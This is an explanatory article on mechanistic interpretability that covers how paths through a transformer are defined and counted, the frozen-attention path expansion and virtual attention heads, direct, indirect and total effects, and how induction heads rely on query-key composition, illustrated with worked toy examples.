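# Paths of different lengths through a transformer, and how to isolate them for circuit analysis

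## What a path through a transformer is and how its length is counted

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost every current language model is a transformer, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each layer of a transformer reads a running sum of the input and all earlier layers' outputs, then adds its own output to that sum. Information from the input can therefore reach the output unchanged or after one or more layers have transformed it. Each such route is a path. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, use paths to find out which parts of a model act alone and which build on one another.

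### The parts of a transformer

The running sum is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It is a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and the model keeps one at each token position. The vector starts as the token's learned embedding. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers often track the difference between two logits, such as those of the right name and a wrong one.

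Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). The attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side, and their job is to move information between token positions. At position i, a head compares a query vector with a key vector from every position j up to and including i. Softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights a_ij, which sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at position i, in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

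head output at i = Σ_j a_ij · x_j · W_OV

Here x_j is the stream at position j and W_OV is a matrix of learned weights. The attention weights determine how much the head takes from each position, and W_OV determines what information it takes. With the attention weights fixed, the formula is linear in x, so doubling the input doubles the output.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes heads as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming features and retrieving facts. A "component" is one attention head or one MLP.

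Most modern models apply layer normalization before a component reads the stream. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (Llama 2 and other models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.) The division makes it hard to separate the sum into its terms, because the divisor depends on all of them. Researchers usually take the divisor from the run they are studying and treat it as a constant. Layer normalization is then a linear map plus a shift, and can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalization out of their equations.

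With the last divisor fixed in this way, the logits are an exact sum of the components' contributions. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so with the embedding the sum has 157 terms. Each term identifies only the last component that wrote it. A head in layer 9 may have read information that a head in layer 2 wrote, but that appears only as part of the layer 9 head's term. Paths split each term further, according to the earlier components it depends on.

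### Four paths through two layers

Write h for the stream as it enters a layer and g(h) for the update that the layer computes. The layer's output is h + g(h), the form that Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, use. Two layers in a row give

h + g₁(h) + g₂(h + g₁(h))

The second layer reads the original stream and the first layer's update together. If g₂ is linear, its output on the sum is the sum of its outputs, and the expression splits into four terms:

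h + g₁(h) + g₂(h) + g₂(g₁(h))

Each term is one path through the model. The input skips both layers in the first term, passes through only layer 1 in the second, only layer 2 in the third, and both in the fourth.

A toy model makes this concrete. Let the stream be a single number, which is also the logit, and let the input be 1. The first layer is one head that writes twice what it reads. The second is a stand-in for an MLP, simplified until it is linear, that writes minus half of what it reads. The head reads 1 and writes 2, so the stream stands at 3. The MLP reads 3 and writes −1.5, and the final logit is 1.5. Divided over the four paths, the same 1.5 looks like this:

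| Path | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|
| Skip both layers | 1 |
| Head only | 2 |
| MLP only | −0.5 |
| Head, then MLP | −1 |
| Sum | 1.5 |

Before the enter-or-skip view was used on transformers, *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) applied it to image-recognition networks built from residual modules, each of which adds its output to its input. The paper gives every path a binary code, with a 1 for each module the path enters and a 0 for each it skips, so a network with n modules has 2^n paths. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) writes out the linear case in full, as a sum over all subsets of the network's layers in which each subset contributes the product of its layers' matrices, applied in order. Real MLPs are nonlinear, so a network that contains them can't be split exactly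 in this way.

Every transformer has a direct path, which skips every layer. It consists of the embedding matrix followed by the unembedding matrix. No attention head brings in information from other positions, so the path's output depends only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can therefore affect only the statistics of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

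### What counts as one step

The length of a path is the number of components it passes through. The direct path has length 0. In the toy model, the head-only and MLP-only paths have length 1, and the path through both has length 2. A path passes through at most one head per attention block, because the heads in a block run in parallel and don't receive each other's output. The longest path through a 12-layer model therefore passes through one head and one MLP in every layer, giving it length 24.

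A path through a head in layer 3, the MLP of layer 3 and a head in layer 8 has length 3. Several other conventions in use give different lengths for the same path.

Someone who counts whole layers gets 2. Kim and Lim work this way: their unit is the complete update of a layer, attention and MLP together, and their "order k" refers to a set of k layers. So does *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), where a path is a list of layers such as [4, 8]. The conversion is loose, because entering a layer can mean several things. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) expands a single layer, after replacing it with a linear approximation, as

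(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

where A stands for the attention block, M for the MLP and I for passing the vector v along unchanged. One layer already contains four routes, and three of them enter it. A route that enters k layers therefore has a length anywhere from k to 2k.

Counting edges, the connections between one component and the next, gives 4 for the example: embedding to first head, head to MLP, MLP to second head, second head to logits. A path's edge count is always its length plus one. Edge counts are also used to measure whole models. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) analyses a network with two attention blocks and two MLPs. The first attention block can receive input only from the embedding, the first MLP from two sources, and so on up to the output, which receives from five. That makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 edges. The same network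 has 2⁴ = 16 paths if each attention block counts as one unit. The two counts are close only because of the network's size, since the number of edges grows with the square of the number of blocks, while the number of paths doubles with each added block.

The 15 edges leave out movement between token positions, which could also be counted. Only heads can move information from one token to another, and a head may also attend to its own position, so the example path involves at most two moves. If every choice of positions counts as a separate path, the total grows quickly. For example, a path through two heads that ends at the tenth token becomes 55 paths. Most path counts avoid this by using a head's full table of attention weights to represent all its moves at once.

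The word "layer" can be misleading. Veit and colleagues describe typical paths in their 110-layer network as about 55 layers deep, but each module contains two layers, so a typical path passes through about 27 modules.

### How many paths there are

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, counted the paths that run through attention heads only. Let the model have L layers with H heads each, and set the MLPs aside. To build a path of length l, first choose which l of the L layers it enters; there are C(L, l) ways to do so, where C(L, l) is the binomial coefficient. Then choose one of the H heads in each of those layers, which gives H^l combinations. The number of paths of length l is therefore

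C(L, l) · H^l

For the total, note that a path has H + 1 options at each layer, any one of the heads or the skip, and makes L such choices. That gives (H + 1)^L. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the shape of OpenAI's much-studied GPT-2 small, the numbers are these:

| Length | Number of head-only paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | negligible |
| 1 | 144 | negligible |
| 2 | 9,504 | negligible |
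| 3 | 380,160 | negligible |
| 6 | about 2.8 billion | 0.01% |
| 9 | about 1.1 trillion | 4.9% |
| 10 | about 4.1 trillion | 17.5% |
| 11 | about 8.9 trillion | 38.3% |
| 12 | about 8.9 trillion | 38.3% |
| All lengths | 13^12, about 23 trillion | 100% |

There are as many paths of length 11 as of length 12, because the number of layers a length-11 path could skip equals the number of heads a length-12 path could use in that layer, 12 in both cases. If paths can also enter or skip each layer's MLP, the total rises to 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion.

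The distribution of path lengths is lopsided because each layer has many heads. In the image networks studied by Veit and colleagues, a path can go either through each module or around it, so the lengths cluster around half the number of modules. With 54 modules, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 of them. A transformer layer with 12 heads has 12 ways through and only one way around, so a path picked at random skips less than one layer on average. Dong and colleagues plotted these distributions for several well-known models and found that GPT-3's was the most extreme, with nearly all paths close to the maximum length.

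Counting paths doesn't measure how much they matter, because each path contributes a vector that may be large, tiny or cancelled by another. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct path contributes an amount of size 1 and that each head on a path shrinks what passes through it to a hundredth of its size. The 144 paths of length 1 then contribute at most 1.44 in total, and the 9,504 paths of length 2 at most 0.95. The 8.9 trillion paths of length 12 contribute less than a hundred-billionth, even if their contributions all point in the same direction. If each head instead halves what passes through it, the upper limit for length 12 rises to about two billion, and the long paths could outweigh all the others. How much the long paths matter therefore depends on how strongly one component's output carries through the next, which has to be measured. In an early measurement on image networks,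 Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's weights in training, came through paths much shorter than the most common ones.

The formula also covers only one of the ways heads build on each other. It tracks the information that heads move between positions, but treats the attention weights as fixed. An earlier head can also affect a later head's attention weights, which changes where the later head attends.

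### Direct, indirect and total effect

Much of the work on paths is part of the search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph that is thought to produce some behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and its edges are the flow of information between them. One well-known circuit is the pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a sequence it has seen before.

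Researchers test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating or patching it. Ablation sets the component's output to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to some other fixed value. Patching replaces the output with the value it had when the model ran on a different input, such as the same sentence with another name. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats ablation as a special case of patching. Setting the output to zero is the simplest choice, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that it can push the model into a state it never reaches on real text. Researchers may learn little from the model's behaviour in that state about how it normally works.

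Such experiments produce three quantities, and the toy model illustrates how they relate. Its head writes 2, its MLP then writes −1.5, and the logit is 1.5. We set the head's output to zero.

- **Total effect.** Let everything after the head react. The MLP now reads 1 instead of 3 and writes −0.5, and the logit falls to 0.5. The head's total effect is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.
- **Direct effect.** Hold the MLP at −1.5, as if it had not noticed the change. The logit falls to 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the head's direct effect is 2, exactly what it wrote.
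- **Indirect effect.** Leave the head's own 2 in the sum, but let the MLP respond as if the head were silent. The logit rises to 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. The head's indirect effect is 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, 2 − 1 = 1. This holds generally in a transformer as long as the final normalization stays fixed, because the logits are then a sum of contributions from the components and change only when a component's output changes. The sizes of the effects depend on the replacement value. If the head's average output over many inputs were 1.5, replacing the 2 with that average would give a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.25.

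In practice, the direct effect is easy to compute by multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, a technique called direct logit attribution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) shows that this approximates the direct effect when normalization is held constant, while ablation measures the total effect. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes the logits as W_U·a + W_U·R(a), where W_U is the unembedding matrix, a is the head's output and R is all the computation that follows. He calls the first term direct and the second indirect. The second term can include more than the head's indirect effect, because later components would write something even without the head. In the toy model, the MLP writes −1.5, and only −1 of that is due to the head.

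"Direct effect" and "indirect effect" have another meaning in causal mediation analysis, the statistical tradition they come from. There, they describe the effect of a change in the input, and the component is a mediator that the change may pass through. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) defines the indirect effect as the part of the input's influence that flows through the component, and the direct effect as the part that goes around it. If the toy model's input changes from 0 to 1 and the head is the mediator, the indirect effect is 1, the sum over the two paths that contain the head. Ablation gave the same number as the head's total effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) uses the mediation meaning when it describes activation patching as a way to compute an indirect effect, so a reader who expects the component-centred meaning will misread it.

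A component's direct effect combines every path that ends with that component, so it can include long paths as well as short ones. In the toy model, the head's direct effect is the head-only path, of length 1, and its indirect effect is the path of length 2. Nothing comes after the MLP, so its whole output of −1.5 is direct effect, but −0.5 of that came along a path of length 1 and −1 along a path of length 2. For a head in the last of 12 layers, the paths that contribute to the direct effect range in length from 1 to 23.

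The toy model's logit can also be broken down by path length: length 0 contributes 1, length 1 contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and length 2 contributes −1. An analyst who stopped at length 1 would predict a logit of 2.5, but the model's actual logit is 1.5. In a real model, nobody can list the paths one by one, so researchers have had to develop methods for measuring how much of a behaviour comes from paths of each length.

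## Separating path lengths exactly when attention patterns are held fixed

Path lengths can be separated exactly in one kind of model, a transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, run with its attention patterns held fixed. Elhage and colleagues worked out the separation for one- and two-layer models and gave an algorithm that finds the total effect of all paths of a given length without computing any path separately.

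### Freezing attention and multiplying out the layers

With its attention weights fixed, a head is linear in its input. To fix them, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice on the same text. The first run is ordinary, and the researcher records every head's attention weights. In the second run, each head uses its recorded weights instead of computing new ones. The output is the same. But if someone now changes the stream at an early layer, the later heads still attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so each one acts on the change as a fixed matrix would. The logits are now a linear function of the tokens, where each token is a vector with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else.

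Write t for the tokens, E for the embedding and U for the unembedding. Let H₁ stand for everything that the heads of layer 1 add to the stream, at all positions, and H₂ for the same in layer 2. With attention frozen, H₁ and H₂ are linear maps, and I passes the stream along unchanged. A two-layer model is then a product with one factor per layer:

logits = U (I + H₂)(I + H₁) E t

Multiplying out gives the familiar four paths, one of length 0, two of length 1 and one of length 2:

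logits = U E t + U H₁ E t + U H₂ E t + U H₂ H₁ E t

Each H is a sum over the heads in its layer, so the expansion of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 1 path of length 0, 24 of length 1 and 144 of length 2. In a deeper model, the order-n term is the sum of all products of n different H's, taken in layer order. Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion trick, and note that Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure.

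The terms of length 1 are simple enough to read directly. For a single head, the product of U, W_OV and E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. With 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for the largest ones. They found patterns of three tokens, such as "keep … in mind", where the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and promotes "mind". They also found a systematic error. If a head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because the head's choice of tokens to promote depends only on the token it attends to, and the current token can change only the strength of the effect.

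### Two heads that act as one

Take a path of length 2, through head h₁ in layer 1 and head h₂ in layer 2. The first head copies information from position k to position j, and the second copies it on from j to i. The total weight from k to i is the sum, over every possible stop j, of the two attention weights multiplied together. That is an entry in the product of the two attention tables. The information also passes through both heads' W_OV matrices, one after the other. The pair therefore works like a single head, with

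attention table = A^h₂ · A^h₁

OV matrix = W_OV^h₂ · W_OV^h₁

where A is a head's attention table and the matrix that acts first stands on the right. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. It is the result of V-composition, in which an earlier head changes what a later head moves.

Suppose both heads put 0.8 of their attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one. The virtual head then puts 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on the token two back, 0.32 on the previous token and 0.04 on the current one. These weights sum to one, as an ordinary head's do. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply any useful information from that position. Heads could also combine in more abstract ways. For example, if one head fetches the subject of a clause and a later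 one attends to the previous clause, together they could fetch the previous clause's subject.

Virtual heads soon outnumber real ones, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. Elhage and colleagues think this could make virtual heads useful for small jobs. A real head has a full attention table and, in most of their models, can copy 64 numbers from each position, which is a lot of capacity for detecting whether a text is in the past or present tense. They speculate that virtual heads matter much more in large models than in the small ones they studied.

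A term can appear in the expansion without being important. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) makes this point about a two-head circuit it builds by hand. The circuit is one of several terms, and it determines the behaviour only if the weight matrices keep the other terms small.

### Measuring all paths of one length together

Measuring what the virtual heads do as a group is awkward because their contribution isn't stored anywhere in the model. Zeroing a real head removes every path through that head, of any length. Evaluating the expanded equation term by term would work, but the number of terms grows exponentially with depth.

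The algorithm of Elhage and colleagues separates what a head computes in a run from what it adds to the stream in that run. It goes like this, always on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and record all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with the recorded weights. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Record the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
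3. Run it again with the recorded weights. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved for that head in the previous run. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the outputs from the run before.

In step 2, only the embedding reaches the stream, so the logits contain only the direct path, and each head's saved output contains only the path of length 1 that ends at that head. Step 3 adds these saved outputs to the stream, so the logits now contain all paths of length 0 and 1. The heads also read from this stream, and because they are linear, each head's new output contains exactly the paths of length 1 and 2 that end at that head. Each further run adds paths one component longer. The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the added length.

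A model with three layers, each handling a single number, is enough to show the whole procedure. The input is 1, and the layers write 1, 2 and 3 times what they read, respectively. In a normal run, layer 1 reads 1 and writes 1, layer 2 reads 2 and writes 4, and layer 3 reads 6 and writes 18. The logit is 1 + 1 + 4 + 18 = 24. The model has no attention weights to record, so the algorithm starts with the run in which every layer adds zero. The stream stays at 1, and the algorithm saves the values the layers compute, which are 1, 2 and 3.

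In the next run, layer 1 reads 1, adds its old 1 and saves 1 again. Layer 2 reads 1 + 1 = 2, adds its old 2 and saves 4. Layer 3 reads 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, adds its old 3 and saves 12. The logit is 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7. Two more runs complete the table.

| Longest path admitted | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Logit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
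| 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 24 | 6 |

The increases are the order terms. Multiplying out (1 + 1)(1 + 2)(1 + 3) gives the same numbers. The paths of length 1 contribute 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, those of length 2 contribute 1·2 + 1·3 + 2·3 = 11, and the one path of length 3 contributes 1·2·3 = 6.

The table's columns also show how much each path length contributes to a layer's output. Layer 3 adds 3, then 12, then 18, so its output of 18 consists of 3 from the path of length 1, 9 from paths of length 2 and 6 from the path of length 3. A component's direct effect combines the contributions of all these lengths, and the saved outputs separate them. Zeroing layer 3 in the ordinary way would have lowered the logit by 18 without showing how much each length contributed.

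An attention-only model with 12 layers of 12 heads has about 23 trillion paths, but the algorithm covers every path length in 14 runs, including the one that records the attention weights. The last run must reproduce the original model's output, so it can be used to check the code for mistakes. A researcher interested only in short paths can stop after three or four runs.

### The result in a two-layer model

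Elhage and colleagues used the algorithm to check their earlier decision to leave virtual heads out of their analysis of a two-layer model. They had scored each pair of heads by the size of the product of the two heads' matrices, relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves, and left the virtual heads out because no pair showed notable V-composition. But many weak pairs could still have an important combined effect.

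The paths of length 2 had what the paper calls "a pretty small marginal effect" on the loss. Most of the improvement over the direct path came from individual heads. When the researchers split the length-1 terms by layer, they found that the second-layer heads were the ones to focus on.

This check now matters more than the scores that prompted it. After publication, the researchers found a bug in the software that computed the pair scores, and the corrected diagram shows more composition between heads than the original. The bug affected only that diagram. The algorithm's result doesn't depend on the scores, because it comes from changing what the model adds to the residual stream and measuring the loss.

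The result is about information that two heads move in sequence. It doesn't show whether the first layer affects where the second layer attends, because the recorded attention weights already include any such influence, even in the run limited to paths of length 1. The influence is large in this model because its second layer contains induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads rely on a first-layer head to determine where to attend.

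A small total can also hide larger effects that cancel. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines another two-layer model without MLPs, removing one first-layer head at a time while keeping one second-layer head active. With the attention patterns preserved, removing one of the first-layer heads made the model worse, and the paper identifies that head as the most important source of V-composition. Removing any of three others made the model better. According to the paper, these three heads help the second layer attend to the right place, but their output also gets into the information it copies and interferes there. Elhage and colleagues' algorithm adds together helpful and harmful paths of the same length. Their small figure for length 2 therefore shows that the virtual heads made little difference overall, but some individual pairs could still have mattered.

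### Loss and normalization

The logits are a sum over path lengths, but the loss isn't. Suppose the logit in the three-layer example is the correct token's lead over its only competitor. The loss at a lead of m is then ln(1 + e^−m), which is 0.313, 0.0009 and almost zero at the running totals of 1, 7 and 18. Paths of length 1 seem to account for nearly all of the drop in loss, although they raise the lead by 6 and paths of length 2 raise it by 11. If the paths of length 2 had been added first, the lead would have gone from 1 to 12 and the loss from 0.313 to 0.000006, and the paths of length 1 would have seemed to reduce the loss by almost nothing.

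The algorithm always adds short paths first. A small marginal effect for length 2 therefore means that these paths change the loss little once shorter paths are included, though they might change it substantially without them. To get contributions that don't depend on the order, an analyst can track the logits, or a difference between two logits, instead of the loss.

The comparison also starts from the loss of the direct path alone, which differs from the loss of a good zero-layer model. A model trained with no layers would learn how often each token follows each other token. In a deeper model, the heads predict part of this, and Elhage and colleagues observe that the direct path learns something closer to the remainder. Some of the gain from adding paths of length 1 therefore comes from reuniting parts that were trained together.

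Layer normalization needs the same treatment as attention. The steps published by Elhage and colleagues mention only attention weights, though their models use normalization. For the sum to be exact, the first run must also record the number by which each normalization divides, and the later runs must reuse it. The early runs are missing most of the stream, so a recomputed divisor would differ and rescale everything that passes through it. In the three-layer example, a final step that divided the total by its own size would return 1 in every run, so the path lengths could not be separated. With real vectors the loss is only partial, but the increases no longer correspond to paths.

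With the divisors fixed, the output is again a sum over paths. But each divisor scales every path through its layer, so paths through different layers are scaled by different divisors. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to compare the importance of virtual heads from different layers.

### What changes when the model has MLPs

Most transformers have MLPs, which stay nonlinear when attention is frozen. The algorithm still runs, and each run still clearly gives the model's output when information can pass through at most a set number of components in sequence. The increases are harder to interpret.

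In a two-layer example with an input of 1, the first layer writes what it reads, and the second, standing in for an MLP, writes the square of what it reads. The runs that allow zero, one and two steps in sequence give 1, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The last increase is 3, but the second layer would write only 1² = 1 if it read the first layer's output alone. The other 2 is the middle term in (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1, which exists only because the second layer reads the input and the first layer's output together. The increase of 3 is therefore the gain from allowing two steps in sequence, not a sum of separate path contributions.

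Later work on larger models has mostly kept attention fixed and found some way around the MLPs, without repeating the measurement of loss by path length. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) start the path after the MLP's nonlinearity. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and a neuron here is one entry in an MLP's long middle vector. With attention fixed, the path from a neuron's activation through one later head to the output is linear. For each neuron, the researchers multiply its activation at an image patch by the recorded attention weight from the output position to that patch and by a vector that depends only on the model's weights, then sum over patches and all later heads. They call the result a second-order effect because it passes through an MLP and then a head. The activation may depend on any number of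 earlier layers, so "second order" describes only the last two components of the path.

This short route carries a lot of information in CLIP. The MLPs' direct contributions to the output are close to constant across images, so they carry little information about any particular image. The second-order effects are selective, and each neuron's is significant for fewer than 2% of images. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages, the model's accuracy at classifying images fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations with averages and let the later layers react, it fell only to 52.3%. (They call this an indirect effect, but in the component-centred sense it is a total effect.) Removing one part of the neurons' influence therefore did more harm than removing all of it. The researchers attribute this to self-repair,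 in which later components make up for the missing activations. They remove the second-order effects from the output itself, so no later component can compensate. The 29.6% therefore measures how much information took this route, while the 52.3% measures how well the model classifies images without the neurons, after later layers have compensated.

Another solution is to freeze the MLPs' nonlinear parts too. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for whole language models, including a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. An MLP in Llama multiplies the stream by two matrices, W and Z, applies a nonlinear function called Swish to the product with W, and multiplies the result entry by entry by the product with Z. Golden holds the Swish part at its recorded value, which makes the MLP's output linear in the stream. He does the same for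 the attention weights and the normalization divisors. The resulting linear map reproduced the model's output with a relative error of around one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand in 16-bit arithmetic. The map works only for the exact input on which he computed it, and even a nearby input needs a new one.

With every part frozen, the layers of such a model multiply out as they do in an attention-only one, and the algorithm would return exact order terms. Golden studies the combined map and the maps of single layers, but does not split them by path length. Anyone who did would have to choose which parts to freeze, a choice that doesn't arise when only attention is frozen. Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1. One could freeze that number and the Z part, and let the W part vary. The output on that input would be the same, but the credit would go to the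 earlier components that wrote what W reads instead of those that wrote what Z reads. The order terms would add up to the right total under either choice, but the individual terms could differ.

A third approach measures how the output responds to a very small change, for which any smooth network is approximately linear. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* uses this approach to sort paths by the kind of component they pass through. It measures the output's sensitivity four times: with everything active, with the attention blocks' contributions set to zero, with the MLPs' set to zero, and with both set to zero. If layers 1 and 3 of the earlier example are attention blocks and layer 2 is an MLP, the four measurements are 24, 3, 8 and 1. Paths that avoid every component then account for 1, attention-only paths for 8 − 1 = 7, MLP-only paths for 3 − 1 = 2, and paths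 through both kinds for the remaining 14. The split is exact for small changes, but it doesn't separate paths by length, since the 7 for attention combines 4 from paths of length 1 with 3 from a path of length 2.

Another approach gives up exact terms and divides credit by rule. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) starts from each component's direct effect on a chosen logit and passes that credit backwards, dividing it at every component among the earlier ones that fed it, until all of it reaches the input tokens. This produces a list of complete paths through heads and MLPs from a single ordinary run, and the paper applies it to models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, on sentences that the model should complete with one of two names, the right name received the most credit 97% of the time. But a path's credit depends on the rule for sharing. The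 paper tests six sets of rules, and those that trace queries, keys and values give each of the three a third of the credit. The list can suggest paths worth testing, but adding up its paths of length 2 wouldn't give the order-2 term.

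## Longer paths that act through queries and keys

The sum over path lengths doesn't include the computation that produced the attention weights the algorithm records. A short path can therefore depend on a longer computation that determined where its heads attend.

Elhage and colleagues describe two other ways an earlier head can influence a later one, besides the V-composition that creates virtual heads. In K-composition, the earlier head changes the later head's keys, and in Q-composition, it changes the later head's queries. Neither reduces to a virtual head, because both change the later head's attention weights, which scale everything that head moves.

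### The induction head

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Take "Humpty Dumpty sat. Humpty", treating each word as one token and ignoring the full stop. The model should predict "Dumpty". The smallest circuit that does this has two heads in different layers:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "Dumpty" now contains the information that the preceding token was "Humpty".
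2. In layer 2, the induction head computes its keys from this stream. The key at "Dumpty" reflects the preceding "Humpty", and the query at the last position reflects the current "Humpty". The two match, so the head attends to "Dumpty".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Dumpty".

Elhage and colleagues tested such heads on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions even though the usual statistics of language are no help there.

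The identity of "Dumpty" travels from the embedding through the induction head to the logits, a path of length 1. The previous-token head isn't on this path, but the copying depends on it.

For example, suppose a match gives an attention score of 4, every other position scores 0, and full attention to "Dumpty" would raise its logit by 10. Softmax gives "Dumpty" a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3) = 0.948, so the logit rises by 9.48. Without the previous-token head's contribution to the keys, all four positions score 0, the weight is 0.25, and the logit rises by only 2.5. The difference of 6.98 requires two heads in sequence, but the frozen-attention algorithm assigns the whole 9.48 to length 1.

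### Expanding the attention score

The path expansion that splits the logits can also split an attention score. Before softmax, the score from position i to position j is x_i · W_QK · x_j, where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Write e for a token's embedding and p for what the previous-token head adds at that position. The layer 2 score is then

(e_i + p_i) · W_QK · (e_j + p_j) = e_i·W_QK·e_j + p_i·W_QK·e_j + e_i·W_QK·p_j + p_i·W_QK·p_j

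Each term pairs a path into the query with a path into the key. If a term gives a high score to matching tokens, it favours these positions in the example:

| Path into the query | Path into the key | Tokens compared | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Current token and attended token | Both "Humpty"s |
| Previous-token head | Direct | Token before the current one and attended token | "sat" |
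| Direct | Previous-token head | Current token and token before the attended one | "Dumpty" |
| Previous-token head | Previous-token head | Tokens before each of the two positions | Last "Humpty" |

Only the term e_i·W_QK·p_j produces induction. Its query comes through the direct path and its key through the previous-token head. That head can write to a different subspace of the residual stream from the embedding, so training can make this term large and keep the others small.

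Induction heads can also use more than this minimum. If one earlier head attends one token back and another attends two back, the first can supply the query and the second the key, which lets the induction head match a longer stretch of text. Elhage and colleagues' corrected diagram of their two-layer model shows two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens.

The number of terms grows faster than the number of paths to the logits. In an attention-only model with 12 heads per layer, each side of a layer 2 score has 13 possible paths, which makes 169 pairs. In layer 12, each side has about 1.8 trillion paths, which makes about 3 × 10²⁴ pairs. The expansion is exact only if the attention weights in all earlier layers stay fixed.

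Each term is a product, so a path into the query has no effect unless something in the keys matches it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from a model whose weight matrices it splits into subcomponents. One query subcomponent is strongly active on copula verbs such as "is" and "are", but has no causal importance on some of these tokens, because it affects attention only when a matching key subcomponent is also strongly active at an earlier token. Measuring only how strongly a path writes into a query would overestimate the path's influence in such cases.

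### Competition between tokens

The expansion is exact for scores, but a head moves information in proportion to its weights after softmax. Each weight depends on the scores of all the available tokens, so a path that adds 4 to every score leaves the weights unchanged. In the example, a score of 4 gives "Dumpty" a weight of 0.948 when three other positions score 0, but only 0.052 when 999 other positions score 0. If one of the three other positions in the first case also scores 4, the weight is 0.49. The path into the key at "Dumpty" contributes the same amount to the score in all three cases.

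Gradients can miss such a path. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in the score hardly changes the weight, so methods that estimate importance from the gradient underestimate the key's importance. Elhage and colleagues warn that this could hide the role of the previous token in induction. In the four-token example, removing the match lowers the weight by 0.70, but the gradient estimate is 0.20. If the match scored 10 instead of 4, the true drop would be 0.75 and the gradient estimate would be 0.001.

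### Testing queries, keys and values separately

A researcher can find out which route an earlier head uses by changing one of the later head's inputs and leaving the other two alone. The test for keys goes like this:

1. Run the model normally and save the stream as it enters the later head.
2. Make a copy of that stream in which zero, an average or a value from another text replaces the earlier head's output.
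3. Compute the later head's keys from the copy, and its queries and values from the saved stream.
4. Recompute the softmax over all positions and let the rest of the model run.

The query test uses the copy only for the queries, and the value test uses it only for the values while keeping the recorded attention weights. In the "Humpty" example, the key test lowers the logit by 6.98 and the value test leaves it unchanged. In a real model, both routes can matter and can have opposite effects, as with the first-layer heads that helped a later head attend correctly but interfered with what it copied.

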